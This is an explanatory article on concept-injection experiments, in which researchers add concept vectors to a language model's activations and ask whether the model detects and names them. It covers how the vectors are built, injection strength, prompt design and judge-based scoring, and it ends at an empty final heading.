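# Detecting and naming concept vectors injected into language model activations

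## What the experiment asks of the model

Concept injection is an experiment on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A researcher takes a pattern of internal activity that stands for a concept, such as "bread", and adds it to the numbers the model computes while it reads a question. The experiment tests whether the model notices the injected concept and can name it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the test in October 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The best Claude models of the time noticed and named the concept in about one trial in five. Other groups have since run the experiment on models whose internals anyone can access, and they disagree about how to interpret the answers. Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this work in *LLM Introspection* for Eleos AI Research, a group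 that studies whether AI systems could have morally relevant minds, and called the results "fairly messy".

### From text to the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The software that runs the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The model's input therefore includes everything it has written so far, so it can pick up facts about itself by reading its own answer. A test for introspection has to guard against that.

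Inside the model, each token starts out as a list of numbers called an embedding. This list is the first state of the token's residual stream, a running vector that passes through the model's layers, of which a large model has dozens. Each layer does two things to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a component called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on the current token alone. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, describe both steps as additions. With $h_i$ for the vector of the token at position $i$, a layer does roughly this:

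$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{Attention}(h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{MLP}(h_i)$$

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory because layers add to the vector and don't overwrite it, so one part of the model can store something there and another part can retrieve it later. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally at each layer for each token. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one. Researchers call the second option sampling at temperature 0.

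A base model is trained on a very large body of text and continues whatever text it receives in a plausible way. Companies then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Claude, for example, writes the part of an Assistant character in a dialogue with a human. Both stages affect how a model talks about itself. The training text contains many examples of people describing their thoughts, and post-training shapes what the Assistant says when someone asks about its thoughts.

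### Steering

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a researcher with access to it can add a term too. This is useful because many concepts correspond, at least approximately, to directions in the space of activations: when a model deals with bread, its activations shift in a fairly consistent way compared with when it deals with other things. By subtracting one set of activations from another, a researcher can isolate that shift as a concept vector $v$, and can then add it back while the model is working on something unrelated:

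$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the injection strength. The later layers process the altered vector as they would any other, and if $\alpha$ is large enough, the model starts to write about bread. This is called steering, and researchers have used it on language models since at least 2023, mostly to change what the models write. Lindsey added a step, telling the model that someone might be steering it and asking whether it could tell.

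### A planted state with a known answer

A chatbot will usually give a fluent answer if someone asks what is going on in its mind, but it would probably do so whether or not the answer had anything to do with its activations. Lindsey (2026) points out in the revised text of the paper that the training data contain many demonstrations of introspection, so a model can learn to talk like an introspective agent without being one. Making up an answer in this way is called confabulation, and psychologists have documented for decades how readily people do it when explaining their own behavior. More conversation doesn't help to tell whether a model is confabulating or introspecting, since both could produce the same transcript.

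Lindsey avoids this problem by setting the internal state first. An experimenter who has added a vector for "bread" to the activations knows what was added and can check whether the model's report matches it. The experimenter can also remove the vector and see whether the report goes away.

If an experiment asks a model about states that arise naturally, instead of injecting them, the model may be able to answer from the text alone. Ji-An and colleagues ran an experiment close to this kind. They computed labels from a model's activations as it read short descriptions of everyday conduct, showed the model a series of descriptions with their labels, and had it label new ones. The model did well, which looked like access to its own activations. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that simple classifiers with access only to the embeddings of the input words could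 predict one version of the labels at least as well as the model did. In another version, they scrambled the labels before deriving the direction in activation space that the model had to report, so that the meaning of the sentences no longer revealed the answer. The model's accuracy then fell nearly to that of always choosing the more common label, so in the original experiment it may have worked out the labels from the sentences and not from its activations.

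In an injection trial, the model has no such sentences to read. The prompt is identical whether the experimenter has injected the concept of bread or volcanoes, or nothing at all. Singh and colleagues are skeptical of much that people have concluded from the test, but they accept that its design meets this requirement, which they call privileged access.

### The "all caps" trial

Lindsey's prompt comes from someone who claims to be an interpretability researcher, a person who studies the internals of models. The researcher explains that "thoughts" can be injected into the model's mind, and that half of the trials will contain a thought about a specific word while the other half will be controls. After a short acknowledgment from the model, the researcher asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so ..."

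For the paper's opening example, Lindsey recorded the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 on a prompt containing text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. The difference is a vector for something like "all caps". Without the vector, Opus 4.1 answered that it didn't detect any injected thought. With the vector added, it began its answer with "I notice what appears to be an injected thought" and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. The prompt it was answering contained no shouting or text in capitals, so this connection could only have come from the injection.

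The experimenter can check the answer's claims that there was an injection and that it had to do with capitals or shouting, but nothing in the design can confirm the rest. Opus 4.1 also called the thought "overly intense" and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey suspects that such details are embellishment, encouraged by the way the prompt describes the situation. Lindsey chose the prompts and the injection strength for this example by hand, although the answer is the one the model gave at temperature 0.

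### Why the question is whether, and not what

If the experimenter had asked what the model was thinking about, the model could have answered correctly without recognizing anything about itself. Lindsey gives the example of a model stimulated so that it is more likely to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, it replies, "I am thinking about love." The answer is true, but "I am thinking about" is a natural way to begin a reply to that question, and the stimulation could then supply the next word. The model need not have registered that it was thinking about love before that word appeared.

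Asking whether a thought has been injected makes it much harder for the vector to produce the right answer just by making a related word more likely. A vector for "love" makes the word "love" more likely, but there is no obvious reason why it should make "yes" more likely than "no". It might do so anyway, so experimenters have to check for this with control questions. If a model says yes when a concept has been injected and no when none has, some step inside the model must have turned the presence of an out-of-place concept into an answer about its presence. Lindsey describes this step as computing whether the model's own representations fit the rest of the context.

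A model can mention an injected concept without detecting the injection. In one failed trial with the vector for "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had clearly affected the output, but the model wrongly denied detecting it. Counting only mentions of the ocean would have scored this trial as a success.

### Four criteria

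Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet before it counts as introspective awareness.

*Accuracy* means the description is true. Models often fail at this, for instance by claiming knowledge they lack or by misdescribing how they did a calculation.

*Grounding* means that a description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it learned the phrase in training rather than by inspecting its own architecture. Injection tests grounding directly because the experimenter changes the state, keeps the text the same, and checks whether the report changes.

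*Internality* means that the causal path from the model's internal state to its report doesn't pass through words it has already written. After writing a few sentences about nothing but bread, a steered model might well conclude that something is pushing it toward bread, but so could any reader of the transcript. Lindsey therefore doesn't count a trial if the model mentions the concept before claiming to notice an injection.

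*Metacognitive representation* means that the model has registered something about its own state, before or while it describes that state. The model must have an internal representation of something like "a thought about love", not just an impulse to say "love". Lindsey says the paper does not demonstrate this directly and calls this an important limitation. As explained above, the yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence. Even then, the model may register only that some thought is unusual in its context, not which thought it is.

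Singh and colleagues think this indirect evidence is limited, because correct answers alone can't establish the kind of representation they are looking for, one that is *about* another representation. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector passes some threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably, and its reports would be accurate, grounded and internal, but it would hardly count as monitoring its own states. They also note that everything a language model does is a computation on activations. A model uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They think researchers will eventually have to look at how the model produces the answer.

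Part of this disagreement is over how much the experiment should require of the model. A signal that amounts to "this doesn't belong here" might satisfy Lindsey's wording, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticize define their targets by function and don't make the stronger claim. Still, the threshold example exposes a real gap. A yes-or-no question deals with the "love" case, but a simple alarm could also answer it correctly.

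The experiment tests functional access, meaning whether information about an internal state is available to the model when it composes an answer. The criterion of metacognitive representation can make it sound like a test for consciousness, because some philosophers hold that such representations are necessary for consciousness. Lindsey allows that the results could arguably count as evidence for access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report, but says that they are not direct evidence about subjective experience and advises against strong inferences about AI consciousness. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later Anthropic study on which Lindsey also worked, and take no position on how access relates to experience.

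### Detection and naming

The question in the prompt has two parts, detection and naming. Detection means the model says it notices an injected thought, and naming means it correctly identifies the concept. A model can do the first without the second, but Lindsey requires both for a success.

Detection is harder to explain than naming. Once a model has said that it notices an injected thought, ordinary steering could produce the name, because the vector is still pushing the model toward oceans and "oceans" is the obvious way to finish a sentence about what the thought is. Lindsey also finds it unsurprising that a model talks about the concept after noticing the injection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald go further. They propose that models detect that something is off without identifying what it is,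 and that they name the concept correctly, when they do, only because of the steering. One testable consequence is that a model's wrong guesses should be words it tends to produce anyway, with no particular relation to the injected concept.

Asking for the name is still useful because a concept vector may carry meanings besides the one the experimenter intended, and a correct name is some evidence that the vector represented the right concept. But asking the model what the thought is about brings back the "love" problem, which the yes-or-no question was supposed to remove. In the "all caps" trial, a push toward shouting could by itself explain why Opus 4.1 talked about loudness. It doesn't so easily explain why the model first said that it noticed an injected thought.

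## Making a concept vector and injecting it

To run the experiment, a researcher must be able to read and change a model's residual stream while the model is running. Lindsey had this access to Claude at Anthropic. Most other groups use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The usual tool is a forward hook, a function that runs each time a chosen layer finishes its computation. Researchers use it to save the layer's output when making a concept vector, and to change that output before the next layer receives it when injecting the vector.

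### Two recipes for the vector

The "all caps" vector came from a contrastive pair, two prompts that differ in one important respect. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's at the same layer mostly cancels what the prompts share and leaves a vector that represents how they differ. Lindsey recorded the activations on the last token before the model's answer, which in Claude's dialogue format is the colon in "Assistant:". By that token, attention has had the chance to bring in information from the whole prompt, which the model is about to use to choose the first word of its reply.

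A contrastive pair can isolate a concept that the text shows without naming, such as writing in capital letters. But it's hard to do this for dozens of concepts in a controlled way. Someone has to write each pair, and Lindsey points out that different models may represent different concepts in response to the same prompt, or represent them on different tokens. Lindsey wanted to compare nine Claude models, and with hand-written pairs, a difference in how well two models detect the vectors might come from the quality of the vectors rather than the models' ability to notice them.

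For the systematic experiments Lindsey therefore used one short template for every concept:

1. Give the model the request "Tell me about desks" and save the activations on the final colon, at the layer of interest. The model doesn't need to answer.
2. Do the same for the rest of a list of 100 baseline words, which includes jackets, gondolas, laughter, honey and fog. The word is always in lowercase.
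3. Average the 100 activations.
4. Do step 1 for a target word, such as "bread", and subtract the average from the result.

In symbols, with $h_w$ for the activation that the template produces for the word $w$:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{100} \sum_{w \in \text{baseline}} h_w$$

Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly selected target words this way, among them dust, milk, secrecy, algorithms and dirigibles. None of them is on the baseline list. (The baseline list has "butterflies" twice, so it really contains 99 different words, which should make no practical difference.)

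The average replaces the control prompt. It captures what all the "Tell me about" requests have in common, such as a user wanting to hear about some noun. Unlike a vector made from a contrastive pair, this vector has no obvious meaning when reversed. Reversing a vector that runs from normal text to capitals gives one from capitals to normal text, but reversing the "bread" vector gives one that points from bread toward an average of unrelated nouns, which isn't a concept.

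Other groups have kept the template and changed the baseline. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages over 100 common nouns, *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unrelated words, and *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a large English vocabulary. Macar and colleagues also compared versions of the same model before and after post-training, and they made new vectors for each version. This is sensible because post-training changes the model's parameters and may shift the direction that represents bread.

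A concept has a different vector at each layer. Lindsey always injects a vector at the layer it came from, and so do Zou and colleagues. This makes it harder to tell why injection works better at one layer than another. The vector from the better layer may represent the concept more cleanly, or the layers above it may be better at reacting to the change. Lindsey acknowledges that the layer results reflect both factors.

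Before using the vectors to test introspection, one should check that they affect the models. Lindsey did this by steering the models strongly with them, and the answers showed the influence of the corresponding words.

### The addition in small numbers

Injection is the addition from the previous section:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation of one token at the injection layer, and $h'$ is what the next layer receives. Several groups have run the experiment on Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google in which each of these vectors contains 5,376 numbers. The example below uses vectors of three numbers, and all its values are invented.

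Suppose there are only three baseline words, and the activations on the final colon are $(9, 6, 7)$ for "desks", $(10, 4, 6)$ for "honey" and $(11, 5, 8)$ for "fog". Their average is $(10, 5, 7)$. If the activation for "bread" is $(11, 3, 9)$, the concept vector is

$$v = (11, 3, 9) - (10, 5, 7) = (1, -2, 2)$$

Now the researcher asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. At one token of that question, the injection layer produces $h = (20, 10, 20)$. With an injection strength of 2, the hook changes this to

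$$h' = (20, 10, 20) + 2 \times (1, -2, 2) = (22, 6, 24)$$

On a control trial, the next layer would have received $(20, 10, 20)$. On the injected trial it receives $(22, 6, 24)$, and the three numbers don't show which part was injected. The model can detect the injection only if its later layers compute from the context that $(22, 6, 24)$ is unusual there.

Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. In the example, these give $(21, 8, 22)$, $(22, 6, 24)$, $(24, 2, 28)$ and $(28, -6, 36)$. A strength of 1 adds exactly the recorded difference between "bread" and the average noun, and higher strengths multiply it. If the strength is high enough, a real model writes garbled text instead of answering the question, so researchers have to search for the limited range that is useful.

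### Where the injection starts and how long it lasts

In Lindsey's protocol, the injection starts at the double newline just before "Trial 1" and continues to the end of the answer. The hook adds the same $\alpha v$ at every token in that span, including the tokens the model writes. Each token has its own residual stream, so the additions don't accumulate from one token to the next. But the layers above the injection layer can carry their effects forward through attention, so an answer token can be affected both by the vector added to its own stream and by the injections at earlier tokens.

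A token can't attend to later tokens, so the model processes the explanation before the double newline exactly as it would on a control trial. The lower layers are also unaffected as long as the text stays the same, since a vector added at the output of layer 37 can't change the activations at layer 20. Until the model writes its first word, an injected trial therefore differs internally from a control trial only above the injection layer and after the double newline.

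Lederman and Mahowald start injecting at the same point in two very large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues study vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They ask the models what they see, whether a thought has been injected, and what the thought is. They start injecting later, at the few tokens that open the model's turn, so the model reads the question without interference.

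They also tried Lindsey's starting point, which in their prompt adds the vector to about 60 more tokens. They showed Gemma-3-27B a blank gray image and measured how often it detected and named the concept without also claiming to see it in the image. The earlier start raised this rate from 8.0% to 18.7% at layer 33 but lowered it from 34.7% to 28.0% at layer 37. When they added random vectors of the same size to the extra tokens, the model almost never answered in the required format.

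The injection can also cover much less text. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a prompt of numbered sentences in which the hook adds the vector to every token of one sentence. Zou and colleagues add it to one of ten tokens and ask the model which one they changed. Other experiments stop the injection before the answer begins, to check that the model isn't relying on how the injection affects the answer itself.

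For each combination of model, layer and strength, Lindsey ran 50 trials with randomly chosen concept vectors and collected 100 tokens of each answer. Unlike the showcase examples, these answers were sampled at temperature 1, so the same vector could produce different answers on different trials. A hit rate of 20% at one setting means about ten of the 50 answers were hits. Macar and colleagues ran many more trials with Gemma-3-27B, usually 100 for each of 500 concepts, or 50,000 in all.

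### The prompt, line by line

Lederman and Mahowald reuse Lindsey's prompt almost word for word, as do Macar and colleagues. Each line of the prompt serves a purpose in the experiment.

The researcher first tells the model that they have access to its neural network and explains that "thoughts" are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts. Without this explanation, "injected thought" could mean almost anything. The explanation also accurately describes, in everyday language, what the hook does.

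The researcher then tells the model that the aim is to test how well it can detect the injections. The question now has a right answer, so a model that has learned to discuss its inner life in general terms, or to deny having one, may be more likely to answer it directly.

The researcher next tells the model that 50% of trials contain an injection, which makes "no" as reasonable an answer as "yes". A model that believed every trial contained one could say yes without checking anything. The researcher also says that the thought will be about "a specific word", which indicates what kind of name to give. Otherwise the model might reply with a mood or a theory about what was done to it.

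The experimenter writes the model's reply, "Ok.", in advance. This reply closes the explanation and keeps the conversation identical from trial to trial. The word needs to be neutral because the model can use any text in this position. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok." with the name of the injected concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason, the models named the concept correctly more often.

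After that, the researcher says they should get started, and the injection begins at the blank line that follows. The words "Trial 1" suggest a long series, but each conversation contains only one trial, so the model can't compare an injected trial with a control or learn from feedback. Macar and colleagues varied the trial number from 1 to 10 to get more answers for each concept, and found that certain higher numbers led Gemma-3-27B to make things up. For example, "Trial 30" reliably made it report apples. Anyone who changes the number should run control trials with the new one.

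The question puts detection before naming. This order is useful because a model that answers the parts in turn has to give its answer on detection before it writes the concept's name. The words "if so" allow a model that has detected nothing to report that and stop.

The colon after "Assistant" comes last, and the model computes the first word of its answer there. Lindsey took the concept vector from this same position at the end of a different request.

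Anyone repeating the experiment on another model will have to fit this text into that model's dialogue format. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Lederman and Mahowald switched this off in Qwen. Otherwise, the model would have reasoned at length while the vector was pushing it toward the concept, and it could have detected the injection by reading its own words.

### Raw strength and relative strength

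The size of an injection depends on the length, or norm, of the concept vector as well as the injection strength, and its effect on the model depends partly on the norm of the activation that receives it. A vector's norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. In the invented example, $v$ has a norm of 3 and $h$ has a norm of 30. At a strength of 2, the hook adds a vector with a norm of 6, which is a fifth of the norm of $h$. If the next token's activation were $(40, 20, 40)$, with a norm of 60, the added vector's norm would be only a tenth of the activation's.

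Lindsey, Lederman and Mahowald, and Macar and colleagues all use raw strength, meaning they multiply the vector as it came out of the subtraction. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) calls raw units the convention in steering research but objects that they make the size of the injection vary unpredictably with the vector and the model.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured how much this matters in Gemma-3-27B. Between layers 21 and 41, the average norm of the raw concept vectors grows about twentyfold, while the activations grow only about threefold. The last column of the table, calculated from their measurements, gives the size of an injection with a raw strength of 4 as a share of the activation's norm.

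| Layer | Norm of the activation | Norm of the raw concept vector | Share added at raw strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 16,343 | 289 | 7% |
| 25 | 35,450 | 663 | 7% |
| 29 | 47,856 | 1,242 | 10% |
| 31 | 40,357 | 1,795 | 18% |
| 33 | 45,314 | 2,394 | 21% |
| 37 | 51,617 | 4,064 | 31% |
| 41 | 51,138 | 5,784 | 45% |

The same raw strength makes a small change at layer 21 and a large one at layer 41. If detection improved in later layers at a fixed raw strength, part of the improvement could come from the larger change. Trying several strengths at every layer, as Lindsey did, reduces this problem, but it still affects comparisons of layers at a single strength. Claude's norms may behave differently from Gemma's.

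The alternative is to set the size of the injection relative to the activation. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues first divide the concept vector by its own norm, which gives a vector $\hat{v}$ of length 1 that keeps only the direction. They then multiply it by the norm of the current token's activation and by the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{v}$$

In the invented example, $\hat{v}$ is $(\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$. With a relative strength of 0.2, the hook adds $0.2 \times 30 = 6$ times this vector, and the result is again $(22, 6, 24)$. At the next token, where the activation norm is 60, the relative method adds a vector of norm 12, while the raw method still adds one of norm 6.

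Zou and colleagues use the same formula, and so does *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which explains that one raw strength would be negligible at some places in a model and overwhelming at others. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* uses the typical norm at the layer instead of each token's own norm, so that every token receives the same vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) keeps a raw coefficient, but rescales all the vectors at a layer to the same norm and reports the relative strength alongside the coefficient. This last approach seems the most helpful because readers can see both what the experimenter did and how large the injection was.

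Relative scaling discards some information. The length of the raw "bread" vector measures how far the model's activations for bread are from those for the average noun, and this distance varies between concepts. At layer 37 of Gemma-3-27B, Macar and colleagues found an average norm of 4,664 with a standard deviation of 982. A raw strength preserves these differences, so concepts with longer vectors get a larger push, which is a drawback if the aim is to compare how easily a model detects different concepts.

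The same relative strength can also have very different effects in different models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* states that relative strength carries the same meaning in every model, which is true of the geometry but not of the effects. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues needed relative strengths about five times larger for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B than for Gemma-3-27B. They attribute this to a few unusually large numbers in Gemma's activations, which Qwen's activations lack. If a few numbers make up most of an activation's norm, a vector with 20% of that norm can be large compared with the rest of the activation.

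A reported strength is therefore hard to interpret without the scale, the layer and the tokens it applied to. Lederman and Mahowald used raw strengths of 3.5 to 6 for Qwen3-235B but 7 to 10 for Llama 3.1 405B. Zou and colleagues settled on relative strengths of 3 to 6, so their vector was several times longer than the activation, but they added it to only one token, in one of the first layers. Raw and relative strengths can also look far apart when they are similar. Macar and colleagues used a raw strength of 4 at layer 37 of Gemma-3-27B, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used a relative strength of 0.2 at the same layer, which is a raw strength of about 2.5 by the norms in the table.

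### What else the vector may carry

The subtraction removes what "bread" has in common with the baseline words. Everything else about the model's response to "Tell me about bread" stays in the vector, and some of it may not be part of the concept of bread. Lindsey lists this as a limitation, because the vectors may also represent other things in the model, and it is hard to determine exactly what a vector represents.

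The vector probably also carries an intention to speak. At the final colon, the model has just read a request about bread and is about to answer it, so the vector may represent being about to talk about bread as much as thinking of it. Lindsey relies on this possibility in a separate experiment, where the experimenter inserts an out-of-place word into the model's response and asks whether the model meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually calls the word an accident, but it more often says it meant the word if the matching concept vector was injected beforehand. Given where the vector came from, Lindsey finds it plausible that it makes the model behave as if it had planned to say the word.

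Macar and colleagues found that the direction along which their 500 concept vectors differ most accounts for 18.4% of the variation among them. They interpreted a closely matching direction with the logit lens, a method that shows which words an activation favors. One end favored words like "facts" and "knowledge", and the other favored words like "confused" and "ambiguous". They suggest that the direction captures something like confidence, or the difference between factual knowledge and vague uncertainty. Injecting a vector labelled "bread" may therefore also raise or lower the model's confidence, which could confound an experiment that asks the model whether it has noticed something. The direction in fact separates the concepts that Gemma-3-27B often detects from those it rarely detects.

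A vector's label, the word put into the template, can also be narrower than the concept the vector represents. When Lindsey injected "secrecy", Opus 4.1 reported a thought that might have to do with "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy". That looser description could be more accurate than the label.

Lindsey suggests obtaining concept vectors in several ways and seeing whether the results agree. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared the usual vectors from text with vectors from pictures, which they made by averaging Gemma-3-27B's activations over an image of an object and subtracting the average for all their images. If both methods isolated the same concept, a picture vector should resemble the text vector for the same object more than it resembles any other text vector. This was true for only 4% of the concepts at layer 13 and for 67% at layer 53. The hit rate also depends on how the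 researcher made the vector, not only on the model. With injection during the answer at layer 37, the model detected and named the concept, without claiming to see it, in 34.7% of trials with text vectors and 4.7% with picture vectors.

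## Scoring the answers

Researchers usually have too many free-text answers to read by hand, so they use a second language model, known as a judge, to decide whether each answer counts as a hit. Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

### What the judge accepts

Lindsey counts an answer as a hit if it meets four requirements. The model must say that it notices an injected thought, and it must name the right concept or something closely related. It must claim detection before or as it mentions the concept, and the answer must be coherent. The judge checks coherence with one question and the other three requirements with another. It can reason in writing before answering YES or NO, and a hit needs YES to both questions.

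The second question comes with examples of answers to accept and reject. The table adapts these examples to an injection of "bread" and adds a garbled answer.

| Answer | Hit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, I noticed an injected thought. The thought was about the word bread. | Yes | It meets all four requirements |
| I think I detect an injected thought about... bread? | Yes | A tentative claim is enough |
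| I find myself being drawn to the idea of bread. | Yes | The claim and the concept come together |
| I do not detect an injected thought. | No | The model denies detection |
| Yes, I noticed an injected thought about volcanoes. | No | The concept is wrong |
| Yes, I detect bread. | No | This could mean actual bread, not a thought about it |
| Bread. The thought is about bread. | No | The answer begins with the concept |
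| No, just my usual thoughts about bread. Oh wait, bread is the injected thought. | No | The claim comes after the concept |
| Bread warm bread bread bread. | No | The text is garbled |

"Bread. The thought is about bread." is correct but fails the internality criterion. Opus 4.1 gave a similar answer, which counts as a miss, when Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer. It denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then claimed to detect an injected thought.

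Some answers are harder to score. After an injection of "dust", Opus 4.1 began with "I notice something unusual", then mentioned dust, and wrote "yes" only in its second paragraph. This answer meets the requirement about order if the opening words count as a claim of detection, which seems reasonable. It's more surprising that "I find myself being drawn to the idea of bread" passes, since it doesn't state that anything was injected, and a model merely inclined to talk about bread might produce the same sentence.

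An answer fails the coherence question if it is garbled, doesn't address what the model was asked, invents a scenario, or denies that the model has mental states at all. For example, injecting "dust" at high strengths led the model to describe a faint speck of dust as if it could see one.

### Four rates

Once the judge has sorted the answers, there are several ways to summarize them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* defines four rates, given here in the terms used so far:

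| Rate | Which trials | What the answer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Injected | Claim to notice an injected thought |
| False positive rate | Control | Claim to notice an injected thought |
| Hit rate | Injected | Claim to notice an injected thought and name the right concept |
| Forced naming rate | Injected, with the start of the answer supplied | Name the right concept |

To measure the forced naming rate, Macar and colleagues begin the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and have the model continue. This separates its ability to name the concept from its willingness to say that it noticed something. A model that always denied detection but always completed that sentence correctly would have a hit rate of 0% and a forced naming rate of 100%. Ordinary steering could produce a high forced naming rate, so a high rate is not evidence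 of introspection.

The detection rate and the hit rate mean little without the false positive rate. Suppose a model claims to detect a thought on 40% of injected trials and 40% of control trials, and names the concept correctly in half of its claims on injected trials. Its hit rate is 20%, matching the best Claude models, but its claims of detection carry no information about whether there was an injection. Macar and colleagues therefore credit a model with introspective awareness only when its detection rate is higher than its false positive rate, and often report the difference between the two, which is zero for this model. Lindsey instead subtracts the false positive rate from the hit rate, which gives minus 20 points. This score is stricter because a claim on an injected trial counts in the model's favor only if it names the right concept, while any claim on a control trial counts against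 it.

### Which answers go in the denominator

Strong injections produce a lot of garbled text, and researchers differ in how they score it. Lindsey divides hits by all injected trials, so a garbled answer counts as a failure. It also counts as a failure for Macar and colleagues, who instruct their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to answer NO when a response is incoherent.

Lederman and Mahowald leave these answers out. Their judge, Claude 3 Haiku, sorts responses into coherent answers, denials that the model has thoughts or can introspect, garbled text, off-topic text and hallucinations. They calculate detection rates from only the coherent answers and the denials, because they consider the other responses no evidence for or against introspection.

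The invented tally below shows how much this matters. It covers 50 injected trials at a moderate strength and 50 at a high one.

| | Moderate strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|
| Claims detection, right concept | 10 | 3 |
| Claims detection, wrong concept | 5 | 3 |
| Denies detecting a thought | 13 | 3 |
| Denies having thoughts at all | 2 | 1 |
| Garbled, off topic or hallucinated | 20 | 40 |
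| **Detection rate, all 50 trials** | 15/50 = 30% | 6/50 = 12% |
| **Detection rate, coherent answers and denials** | 15/30 = 50% | 6/10 = 60% |
| **Hit rate, all 50 trials** | 10/50 = 20% | 3/50 = 6% |
| **Hit rate, coherent answers and denials** | 10/30 = 33% | 3/10 = 30% |

At the moderate strength, the same 50 answers give a detection rate of 30% when all trials count and 50% when only coherent answers and denials count. At the high strength, the first rate falls to 12% and the second rises to 60%, so the choice of which trials to count can reverse a comparison between strengths.

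Both calculations are legitimate, but they measure different things. Lindsey's measures how often an injection leads to a correct report, while Lederman and Mahowald's measures how often the model detects the injection when it can still answer. Because the injection determines which answers stay coherent, the trials left in the second calculation may be few and atypical. Lederman and Mahowald keep a strength if at least 5% of answers are usable at every layer. They try each of their 821 concepts once per layer and strength, so a rate at one setting could be based on about 40 answers. They also drop strengths at which detection stays below 25% even at the best layer, which raises the averages in their main results.

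Their percentages therefore can't be compared directly with Lindsey's, because the grading differs as well as the denominator. They ask their judge to be "VERY lenient" about names, so "cold" counts as a correct name for "snow" and "hamburger" for "food". Their grading prompt also labels "algorithms...wait, I think that's the injected thought!" as a correct detection and has the judge record separately that the concept came first. Lindsey's judge would have to reject that answer because of the order. If a paper gives the full counts, as in the tally above, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

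### When the judge is wrong

A judge can reject a real hit or accept an answer that isn't one. When hits are rare, wrong acceptances do more damage, because there are many more failures for the judge to get wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out the size of the error in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Let $\theta$ be the true hit rate, $q_1$ the probability that the judge accepts a real hit (its sensitivity), and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects a failure (its specificity). On average, the judge will report a rate of

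$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

A fairly good judge might have $q_1 = 0.90$ and $q_0 = 0.95$. If the true hit rate is 20%, the measured rate is $0.18 + 0.04 = 22\%$, which is close enough. But if the true rate is 5%, the measured rate is about 9%, nearly double. If the model never succeeds, the measured rate is still 5%, so a measured rate of a few percent could consist entirely of the judge's mistakes.

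If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are known, one can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For a reported rate of 22%, this gives $(0.22 - 0.05)/0.85 = 20\%$. People have to label a sample of answers by hand to estimate the two values. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that estimates from one tested model apply to another. This seems particularly relevant here, since a judge that scores Opus 4.1's careful paragraphs correctly may make more mistakes on a smaller model's half-garbled ones.

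Lindsey and Macar et al. both report their judges' verdicts without such a correction, though Macar et al. acknowledge that the judge may introduce systematic biases. Lindsey's control trials provide some reassurance. A judge that mistook 5% of plain denials for claims of detection should produce about five false positives in 100 control trials, and Lindsey found none. But this shows only that the judge can recognize an ordinary "no". The controls don't test how well it handles answers like the "ocean" one, in which the model denies an injection and then talks about the sea, because those answers occur on injected trials.

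Lindsey's judge is also told which concept to look for, so it could accept a vague answer as a match. In a different experiment, where the model answers with a single word, Lindsey avoids this by showing the judge that word and a list of ten concepts, including the injected one, and asking which is most closely related. Random guessing gives a baseline of 10%. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tests whether models report an injected vector for pain. It scores free-text answers with a judge from a different model family that sees only the model's statement.

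### Scoring without a judge

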